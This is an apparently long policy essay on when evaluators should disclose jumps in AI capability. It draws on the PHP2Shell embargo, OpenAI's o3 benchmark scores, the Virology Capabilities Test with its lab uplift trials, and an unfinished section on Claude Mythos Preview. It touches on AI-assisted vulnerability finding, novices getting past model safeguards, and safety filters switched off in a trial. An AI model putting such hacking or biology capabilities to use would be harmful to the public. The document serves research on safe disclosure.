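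The flaws stayed secret until the Tuesday, when Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, describes several leaks. Someone posted anonymously on the forum Hacker News, and a video of Calif's attack program, PHP2Shell, was posted and then removed. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP brought its release forward by a day but could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix.

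That evening CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), an advisory from the team that protects the EU's institutions, told organisations to prepare to patch immediately and to consider cutting off sites they couldn't patch. It contained no technical details, because none were officially public. On the Wednesday, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Japanese banks were among them. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation also temporarily limited access to their sites. People could do a lot to protect themselves knowing only that a serious flaw existed and when the patch would arrive.

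The leaked details were less useful. The most repeated advice was to switch off a particular setting, but Daubois explains that this helped only against a second, related flaw. None of the outside articles he had read included the official advisory's first recommendation for the main flaw. An evaluator who plans to stay silent until a deadline should therefore have a short, accurate statement ready in case the finding leaks early.

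### One company breaks the embargo

The security company Chainguard released repaired versions of PHP at 07:41 UTC on the Wednesday, more than six hours before everyone else. This let attackers study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security vendors had confirmed attacks, and that coordinated disclosure rules allow early release once that happens. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that the vendors had seen only people probing and trying to break in. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sided with the Foundation, arguing that someone is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

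Amazon later reported attempts going back to 17 October, so Lorenc was right that some attackers had started early. But Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, found dozens of experts who said on 23 October that no attempt had yet succeeded. The two sides disagreed about how much evidence should end an embargo and who decides. The hundred or so vendors had apparently not settled either question well enough to prevent the argument.

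Lorenc's account also suggests that publishing a fact can help others find the details being withheld. On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, Lorenc said, the company found the same flaw using its own tools and a leading AI model, with a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Chainguard employs skilled people, and it has an interest in making the discovery sound easy because that supports its decision to release early. Even so, the product's name was apparently a large part of what it needed to find the flaw.

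The damage so far seems limited. By 29 October the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) also describes a campaign that the security company Dream attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers broke into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October, and concentrated on two that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. They seem to have written their own attack program specifically for the make of firewall they attacked.

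By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins can't settle the question. German officials found the flaw harder to exploit than they had expected, but many operators had also patched their servers or taken them offline, which is what the warnings were for. The danger also hasn't passed, since Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never be patched.

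### Shorter deadlines

Within a month of the PHP release, two organisations that find many flaws announced shorter deadlines, both citing AI. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google's Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year. Attackers with similar tools may find the same flaws while a vendor is still working on a fix.

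Attackers can also work out what a patch fixed by comparing the old code with the new, and AI models now do this very quickly. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (UT Austin RSOC, 2026) reports that attacks on WordPress, the popular website software, began about 90 minutes after its emergency patch came out on 17 July 2026. Withholding the details after a fix no longer keeps them secret, so Project Zero has dropped the 30 days it used to allow before publishing them. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a vulnerability in nearly every case. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

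Vendors persuaded Project Zero to make the change gradually. They feared that a sudden cut would expose flaws they couldn't yet fix. They also warned that staff might neglect worse problems to meet a deadline, or give up if the deadline seemed impossible. A developer's safety team could react the same way to an evaluator's deadline.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made on or after 1 January 2027. The company said the old norms were based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, and that it now sees this happen more often. It will still negotiate over flaws that vendors can't fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

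The PHP case shows what these deadlines might have meant in practice. The table counts from Calif's report on 11 August.

| Deadline | Who uses it, or will | When it would have expired | State of the PHP fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Anthropic for serious flaws from 2027; Project Zero from 2028 | 10 September | The team had not yet put a fix up for review |
| 45 days | CERT/CC; Anthropic for other flaws from 2027 | 25 September | The team put its fix up for review that day |
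| 60 days | Project Zero from February 2027 | 10 October | Work continued for another eight days |
| 90 days | Project Zero now | 9 November | Users had had the patch for 19 days |

The Foundation's staff worked through weekends and eventually around the clock, so they probably couldn't have met a 30-day deadline. But two teams had reported the same flaw on the same day, and a third company apparently found it in one night. Every extra week of secrecy gave attackers another chance to find it. Exceptions for difficult fixes give developers more time, but they don't reduce this risk.

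### A capability has no patch

Coordinated disclosure works for software because somebody can usually fix the flaw. The PHP flaw involved about 100 vendors, but they were all waiting for the same patch. No such patch exists for an AI model's ability to find flaws or design toxins. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, restrict who may use it or delay its release. None of these steps stops another company from building a model with the same ability.

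Rivals may do so soon. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found, they grow by about three-quarters in 90 days. A model that was 50% ahead of the trend when tested would be behind it by the time a 90-day deadline expired. Rivals that kept to the trend would have reached the model's level while the evaluator was still keeping the jump secret.

A deadline can still give people time for tasks they can finish. If a model has become much better at hacking, the maintainers of important software can use it to find and fix the worst flaws in their code before others get similar tools. Anthropic's Project Glasswing tried to make this possible. The developer would first have to check the result, strengthen the model's safeguards and protect the model from theft. Government agencies may need to warn hospitals or power companies that the developer has no relationship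 with. A 2024 proposal to extend coordinated disclosure to AI capabilities would involve governments from the start.

If a model becomes much better at persuading people or at doing AI research, there is no equivalent of a software patch to finish, so 45 days of private notice might achieve very little. A deadline would then mainly ensure that the public eventually hears about the change.

A disclosure deadline works only if the finder has the right to publish. People who find software flaws can often test a copy of the program on their own computers, and they don't need the vendor's permission to describe what they found, so vendors take their deadlines seriously. If an external evaluator's contract lets the developer veto publication, the developer can ignore any deadline. The two would have to write the publication date into their agreement.

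Project Zero's latest policy suggests how to word the deadline. The team will still track whether a vendor has fixed a flaw, but this no longer affects the publication date, because the two sides kept having to negotiate over what counted as fixed. Deciding that would be even harder for a capability, since safeguards are rarely complete and nobody can say when society is ready. Setting the deadline a fixed number of days after the evaluator's first report would avoid the negotiation. The agreement would also need to specify what ends the wait early, such as a leak or the model's release, and who judges the evidence, so that the parties don't repeat the dispute between Chainguard and PHP.

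Early notices would also need more care than they do in software. Project Zero's notices reveal little partly because they are routine. The list has many entries, and readers can't tell which are alarming. An evaluator could do the same by publishing a report date for every evaluation it begins, whatever the result, if developers let it disclose that the tests were taking place.

The deadline should also cover less than it does in software. Once most users have installed a patch, the technical details of a flaw are much less dangerous and help other programmers avoid the same mistake. But the prompts and tools that drew a dangerous ability out of a model may work just as well on next year's models, so waiting until a set date does not make them safe to publish. An evaluator could promise to publish the existence, size and domain of a jump by a certain day without promising to publish the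 method.

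## OpenAI's o3 in December 2024: results announced before the model was final

OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 December 2024, the last of its 12 days of product announcements. To show the jump in capability, it cited results on two benchmarks that outside organisations had built. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, had tested o3 on its ARC-AGI puzzles. Epoch AI, a research group, had assembled the FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI ran that test itself. The o3 that OpenAI released to customers in April 2025 was a different model, and both organisations measured lower scores for it than OpenAI had announced in December.

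### ARC Prize's test and what it cost

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

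ARC Prize ran o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles with two computing budgets that OpenAI had chosen. With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%. With 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. Most of the jump therefore appeared at the smaller budget, but even that was large. o3 used about 335,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per puzzle at the smaller budget and 57 million at the larger one.

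The cost of the test was harder to state because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that ARC Prize first put the cost of a separate set of 400 public puzzles at $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, which was apparently about ten times higher. At that price, the smaller run on the 100 puzzles would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit for the public leaderboard on which o3 had taken first place. In December 2025 ARC Prize changed the price again, to $80 per million tokens, which puts the smaller run at $2,680 and the larger one at $456,000. Token counts are a better way to report the budget of an unreleased model because they stayed the same while the price changed.

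ARC Prize disclosed several weaknesses in the result. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The model still failed some very easy puzzles. A large combination of programs from a public competition, which used little computing power, had also scored 81% on the benchmark's private puzzles. Software could therefore already solve most of them, and the surprise was that a general-purpose model now could too. ARC Prize nevertheless told readers that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating, which was a lot to conclude from one benchmark and a model trained on its public puzzles.

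### A mathematics score that nobody outside had checked

More than 60 mathematicians helped write FrontierMath's problems, which Epoch AI kept unpublished to avoid leaks. When the benchmark appeared in November 2024, Epoch AI reported that the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25%.

Epoch AI's methodology page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, later made clear that Epoch AI had no part in that test. Epoch AI also said that it did not know why its results differed from OpenAI's, but suggested possible reasons.

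OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI disclosed this only around the time of the o3 announcement. In January 2025, an Epoch AI contractor complained about this in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The contractor believed that most problem writers had expected Epoch AI to keep the questions and answers fully private and to be the only one running the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier.

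Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then stated that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the questions and nearly all the solutions. Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. However, the contract had never stopped Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them.

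The usual protection against this kind of access is a holdout set, problems whose answers the developer never sees. Besiroglu mentioned one in his apology, but according to the later statement, Epoch AI was still finalising its 50 problems. It therefore had no finished holdout set to check the 25% when OpenAI announced it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running a holdout test.

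In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that even the new set would be compromised, because OpenAI would own its questions and could read them in advance. A determined company could pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems, and any test run on the developer's own servers carries that risk. Withholding the solutions still helps somewhat, because it makes cheating slower and more deliberate.

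There is no public evidence that OpenAI cheated. It said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3, and it had promised Epoch AI verbally not to train on the problems. It also had little time to train on them, because the mathematicians seem to have started writing them only around September. But readers had to take all this on trust, and in December most did not know there was anything to ask about.

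### Why the April scores were lower

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath result two days later, and ARC Prize published *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) on 22 April.

| Test | Who ran it | Version of o3 | Computing budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, December 2024 | ARC Prize | Preview | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI, December 2024 | ARC Prize | Preview | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
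| ARC-AGI, April 2025 | ARC Prize | Released | "Low" setting | 41% |
| ARC-AGI, April 2025 | ARC Prize | Released | "Medium" setting | 53% |
| FrontierMath, December 2024 | OpenAI | Preview | Not stated | Just over 25% |
| FrontierMath, April 2025 | Epoch AI | Released | Apparently up to 100,000 tokens per problem | About 10% |

The two rounds of tests differed in at least three ways, any of which could have lowered the scores. Some news coverage nevertheless treated the lower scores as a broken promise. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, for example, reported that the model had performed worse than OpenAI originally stated.

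OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The company had adapted it for chat and other products, had not trained it directly on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and did not offer customers as much computing per question. Candid.Technology quoted Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying the changes made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general.

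The token limits for FrontierMath probably differed too. Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold in November 2025, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly reaching the old one, so its limit in April must have been about 100,000. OpenAI may have allowed far more, or given the model better tools. A similar gap had already appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay on the same forum, discusses OpenAI's score of 32% for o3-mini, compared with the 11% Epoch AI had measured. A developer's set-up may therefore be able to triple a score without any trickery, although the questions may have differed in that case too.

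OpenAI may have tested o3 on an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between OpenAI's score of 25% and Epoch AI's 10%. The standard error is about 3 percentage points for 25% on 180 problems and about 2 for 10% on 290, so the gap is roughly four times the combined error. However, if the added problems were harder, the same model would have scored lower on the larger set.

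The benchmark also had errors in 42% of its problems, which a corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed in June 2026. Both o3 scores came from the flawed version, so neither exactly measured the model's mathematical ability.

Nobody has published a test that varies these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The released o3 still showed a jump, though a smaller one. ARC Prize found that comparable reasoning models levelled off at about 30% on its puzzles, well below the released o3's 53%. On FrontierMath, the released o3's 10% was still several times the best score any model had in November.

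### What to state when announcing a jump

Epoch AI could have prevented much of the confusion by publishing a short notice on the day of the announcement. The notice could have said that OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for a development version of o3, that the released version might differ, and that OpenAI had not stated its computing budget. It could also have said that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see the solutions, and that Epoch AI had not run the test. All of this was true in December, and none of it would have helped a rival or an attacker. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, so an evaluator should get the right to disclose its funders and their access to its data before it signs a contract.

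Both organisations now publish most of these facts routinely. When OpenAI gave Epoch AI early access to GPT-5.4, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* stated that OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in the three lower tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the 53 whose solutions OpenAI did not have. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the rest.

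Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The check is worth copying, but a small holdout set can detect only a large advantage. With 53 problems held out, the gap would have had to be about 15 points for Epoch AI to be fairly sure it was not due to chance. To detect smaller effects, an evaluator needs to hold out more problems and finish them before the developer announces a score.

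A paid evaluator can still run an honest test if it is free to publish a bad result. Epoch AI accepted money and computing credit from xAI to test its model Grok 4, but it signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. It reported a score of 2% on the hardest tier and explained that network errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems.

Missing answers can badly distort a score. In April 2025, ARC Prize ran the released o3 at its highest setting, and the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, getting 82% of those right. Counting the other 63 as failures would have given a score of about 30%. The model tended to answer easier puzzles first, so the 82% was probably far too high. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard but published the numbers with a warning not to rely on them.

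Budgets and tools still cause disagreement about headline scores. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the company's new model had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark made of small interactive games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported both that score and a second one, 62.7%. In the higher-scoring set-up, the model could reuse its earlier reasoning between moves, while in ARC Prize's standard set-up it kept only the notes it chose to write. The higher score cost $19,000 to produce and the lower one $26,000. Both scores are correct, but readers comparing models need to know which set-up produced each.

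A fixed budget makes such comparisons easier. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave each of five AI systems the same 68 unsolved problems and $300 per problem. They argue that even impressive one-off announcements of solved problems are no substitute for a systematic study.

Finally, the evaluator should test the model again when customers get it, and publish the new score as prominently as the old one. This can be quick. Epoch AI had its result two days after o3's release, and ARC Prize had one after six days. The developer can help by saying in advance whether it expects the released version to differ from the one tested.

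### What a three-month delay would have changed

The December announcement was right that models were about to get much better at mathematics. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) reports that Epoch AI added a fourth tier of research-level problems to FrontierMath in July 2025. The best score on the tier was then about 5%, and Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, Epoch declared the tier saturated because models had solved every problem in it at least once. GPT-6 Astra alone scored 97.6%.

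This means it was a mistake to dismiss the whole announcement after seeing the April scores, though the 25% score may still have been inaccurate.

If Epoch AI and ARC Prize had persuaded OpenAI to wait until 20 March 2025, Epoch AI might have finished its holdout set and run its own test, and ARC Prize might have tested a version of o3 that had not trained on its puzzles. But both would have needed continued access to the preview model. OpenAI was replacing that model, so by March they might have had a careful measurement of a version that nobody would use.

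The public would have had 27 days' notice of o3's release instead of 117. Outside safety researchers would also have lost time. According to notes Willison took while watching the announcement, OpenAI used it to invite them to apply to test o3, which it couldn't have done openly while keeping the model secret.

Staying silent about o3 would not have hidden the general approach from rivals either. Willison's notes list reasoning models that Google and two Chinese developers, Qwen and DeepSeek, had already shown. By 29 January 2025, ARC Prize was publishing results for DeepSeek's R1.

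The two organisations had little power to delay the announcement anyway. OpenAI had its own FrontierMath score and could announce it whenever it liked. ARC Prize could have refused to appear at the event, but then the public would have heard about the jump without the details ARC Prize supplied about samples, tokens and training. The better option was to publish immediately and label the results as preliminary.

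Epoch AI took roughly that approach in 2026, when it learned that its benchmark was faulty. OpenAI's testing had found more errors than expected, which was one benefit of giving the company access to the problems. On 11 May, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Mathematicians had not finished checking them, and corrected scores were still a month away, but readers already knew to treat the old scores with caution.

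Waiting also would not have prevented any misuse, because a reader can't do harm with the news that a model solves grid puzzles or hard mathematics problems. The only benefit of a delay would have been accuracy. If o3 had made the same jump on a test of laboratory skills for handling viruses, its evaluators would have had to consider what an attacker might learn from the score.

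## The Virology Capabilities Test: publishing the score and keeping the questions

The nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety led the work on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can advise a researcher whose laboratory experiment with viruses has gone wrong. The test already existed when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the two groups announced o3's results within a week. The model set the record with a score of 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The team published the scores but kept the questions private.

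### How the test works

Virologists learn much of their trade from colleagues, because papers rarely explain why a procedure fails. The test is meant to measure this tacit knowledge. A typical question describes a virus growing in a certain type of cell under certain conditions and what has gone wrong, and the test-taker has to identify the most likely cause.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team built the test. The team recruited virologists with nearly six years of research experience on average, and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and the team dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which included an image.

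The experts' average looks low partly because the scoring is strict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question offers four to ten statements, and the model must pick out all the true ones. If every question had six statements, someone who judged each statement correctly 78% of the time would get about 22% of the questions right, and someone who did so 87% of the time would get about 43%. A model could therefore double the experts' score if it were only moderately more reliable on each statement.

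The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI or help from colleagues. o3 outscored 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered. But virologists normally ask their colleagues, and the answer key records what several virologists agreed on, so working alone put the experts at a disadvantage. In March 2025 a funder paid for a study of how groups of experts would do, according to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025).

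Models had improved steadily since early 2024, although the result seemed sudden to people who read it. When the team tested older models, it found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already beaten the median expert in February 2024. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short forum post about the test, argues that the delay in discovering this is a reason to assess models more rigorously before companies release them.

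### Private notice to the developers

The authors sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication, according to Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, an exclusive report for TIME. The companies responded in different ways:

- xAI published a risk framework in February 2025 that acknowledged the paper. It said the company would "potentially utilize" safeguards such as training its model Grok to decline harmful requests.
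- OpenAI said it had released o3 and o4-mini with new biological safeguards, which caught 98.7% of unsafe conversations in a thousand-hour test.
- Anthropic included its models' scores in its safety reports but did not propose specific safeguards in response.
- Google declined to comment.

It is hard to know how much of this the early notice caused, because the companies may have planned some of it anyway. The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* says the paper led xAI to add safeguards, but xAI's own wording in February was much more tentative.

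### What the team kept back

The team published the finding, its size and domain, and the names of the models. It kept the test questions out of public view. It also left a small amount of virology out of the test because it judged the material too hazardous, so even a leak of every question would do limited harm.

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI and SecureBio later showed why this second step matters. They used eight biology tests, including the VCT, and list only two as public. A few participants found questions from both public tests posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data on one of those tests early. The VCT has stayed useful for longer. In April 2026, SecureBio ran it on an unreleased version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any of the experts.

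Keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from checking the answers. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models' answers consistently differed from the experts' key. The experts may have been wrong, given the errors in FrontierMath's private problems.

Outsiders can't easily tell when a private test changes. The developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, says the full VCT has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. In April, SecureBio was still giving the total as 322. The developer used only the text questions. Its figures imply there are 107 of these, but the original test had 101. SecureBio may have revised the test, but readers comparing Beam's score with o3's can't tell what changed.

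These problems affect many safety reports because the VCT is one of the three most common publicly described tests of biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

### The warning and what it gave away

A VCT score contains no methods, unlike the H5N1 papers of 2011, which described how to alter a virus. Publishing the score may still create an attention hazard, because would-be attackers could learn from it that a chatbot could help them. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, one of the test's authors, told TIME that a lack of expertise was a major reason past attempts at biological weapons failed. Would-be attackers who lack expertise would be especially interested to learn that expert advice was now available.

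The score was also probably news to some attackers. After finishing the test, SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part whether they used AI models in their work, and all of them said no. If professionals had not noticed how useful the models were, some attackers probably hadn't either.

But officials and companies who could reduce the risk may not have noticed either, and they had more to do. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months, and wanted them to give unrestricted models only to people with a legitimate need, such as university virologists. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called for mandatory testing before release, because only the most responsible companies were doing it at the time. Neither could have made the case as well in public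 without the scores. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) adds that people had long advised waiting for dangerous capabilities to appear before acting, and that those capabilities might now be appearing.

Publishing the score was probably right, mainly because the models were already public. Anyone could ask one about a failed experiment, and withholding the score would not have changed that. The argument for publishing is weaker for an unreleased model, since the developer can still add safeguards before attackers can use it.

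Publishing the scores without naming the models would have made it slightly harder for an attacker to choose one, but it would also have removed the pressure on the companies. SecureBio has since put all its scores on a public dashboard covering nine companies. As with Project Zero's notices, routine publication makes any single result less conspicuous. But the dashboard also reports how well safeguards work, so a reader could look for a model that is both capable and poorly protected.

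### From answering questions to growing viruses

The main objection to the test is that someone who can ask such detailed questions is already nearly an expert. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that a beginner can use manuals, tutorials and the models themselves to get far enough to become stuck, and that the test covers the problems virologists think are hardest to solve without help.

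Zhang and colleagues tested part of that reply. They had ten novices from fields such as English and philosophy answer written biology questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. On the VCT, the novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while the experts scored 22.2%. Across all eight tests, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio.) The study shows that beginners can use AI to answer a good question, but it did not test whether they would know what to ask, because an expert had already written each question.

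The same study reports that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is less alarming than it sounds, at least for the VCT, because the test leaves out the most hazardous material, and there is little reason for a model to refuse a question about an ordinary laboratory method.

A second objection is that growing viruses takes practical skill, which text may not be able to teach. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) describes a trial that tested this in the summer of 2025. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was a harmless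 one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

The trial found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure, completing all three core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The organisers had chosen the models partly for their VCT scores and had switched off the safety filters, so neither weak models nor refusals easily explain the result. Hong and colleagues conclude that tests like the VCT may overstate how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory.

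But the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful benefit. Its planners had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The AI group also got further on average, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

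In November 2026 SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. A lack of practical skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and better advice might remove part of the problem. Models from 2026 gave correct answers more often, but nobody has yet published a repeat of the full trial with them, so it is unclear how much their more accurate answers would help a beginner.

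SecureBio's scientists have also questioned how much inexperience protects against misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. SecureBio builds tests of biological risk and has an interest in people taking those tests seriously, but the three also draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

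Complete beginners may be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more than beginners, because they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers. Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

The VCT showed that models could give expert advice, but not that a beginner could act on it. SecureBio made much the same distinction in 2025, when it said that the test does not measure danger as such and that laboratory studies would follow. Some of the publicity went further. The subtitle of the AI Frontiers article, for example, said that the models were "lowering barriers to the development of biological weapons".

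### What the reporting guidance covers

Evaluators facing a similar choice can now consult at least three sets of guidance. The most detailed is STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Donoughe and another SecureBio researcher co-wrote it. It grades the reports that developers publish about their models on 28 criteria, with full, half or no credit for each. For instance, a report must explain which threat a test is relevant to, and for full credit it must say what score would indicate a dangerous ability and whether the evaluator chose that score before running the test.

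STREAM assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if it describes the test clearly enough for readers to spot the flaws. Developers can leave out sensitive details without losing marks if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from it.

The second set comes from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into what evaluators can publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what should stay between the parties responsible for the model's safety. The tier can change with the result. Researchers may decide to publish little more than an overall level of risk if a model has crossed a capability threshold. If they are claiming that a model lacks an ability,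 some experts think they should publish more than usual so that others can check the claim.

There are good security reasons for this, but it means the public may get the least evidence about the most alarming results. A developer could also use the rule to hide an embarrassing finding. The Forum's experts disagreed on some points, and many wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation methods, which the tiers reserve for trusted experts.

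Canada's AI safety institute wrote the third set, the 2026 post for the AAIMES Network on what evaluators should share. It covers all kinds of AI evaluation and recommends openness by default. At a minimum, it says, evaluators should report:

- what the test was for and where its results apply
- how they measured the ability
- which model they tested, and with what settings
- the limits of the result, including its statistical uncertainty
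- any conflicts of interest.

How much more evaluators share depends on whether the audience is the public, a trusted body such as a government, or the developer. The post lists three things to consider withholding: datasets with safety-critical information, adversarial test findings that would help an attacker, and test questions that could leak into training data. It says evaluators may need to withhold a large share of their questions to prevent leaks, but that nobody has settled how large.

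| Decision | STREAM | Forum's tiers | Network's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Publish at least one, redacted if necessary | Publish a safe example and keep private sets private | Describe how the set was built |
| Elicitation method | Describe it in enough detail to interpret the result | Share details with trusted experts | Withhold anything that would help someone misuse the model |
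| A specific model's weaknesses | Omit sensitive details, with a statement from an outside body | Keep private until fixed, or for a set time such as 12 months | Tell the developer or government institutes |
| When to publish an alarming result | No rule | No rule, except for exploitable weaknesses | No rule |
| Who makes the decision | No rule | Left to the evaluation team | No rule |

### When to publish, and who decides

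The VCT had to make the decisions in the last two rows of the table on its own. STREAM asks developers to state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before releasing the model, but it sets no minimum. The Forum's 12-month example applies to a specific weakness that the developer can fix, not to a general improvement in virology.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to wait for better evidence before publishing. If SecureBio had held back its scores until the laboratory trial was published, the public warning would have come in February 2026 instead of April 2025, along with a mostly reassuring result based on models that companies had since replaced. Human studies take too long for evaluators to wait for them before publishing a benchmark score, but they are a good reason to describe the score cautiously.

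An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing Active Site's trial and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models in the trial. This probably mattered little because the result suggested a small effect. If the trial had found a large effect, the Forum's representative would have helped decide whether to tell the public about a danger in its members' products.

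## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: a government institute confirms a jump in hacking ability

SecureBio's virology scores were for models that anyone could already use. In April 2026 the British government's institute, AISI, reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders. It was a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. AISI published its test results the week after Anthropic announced the model.

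### From a leak to a restricted release

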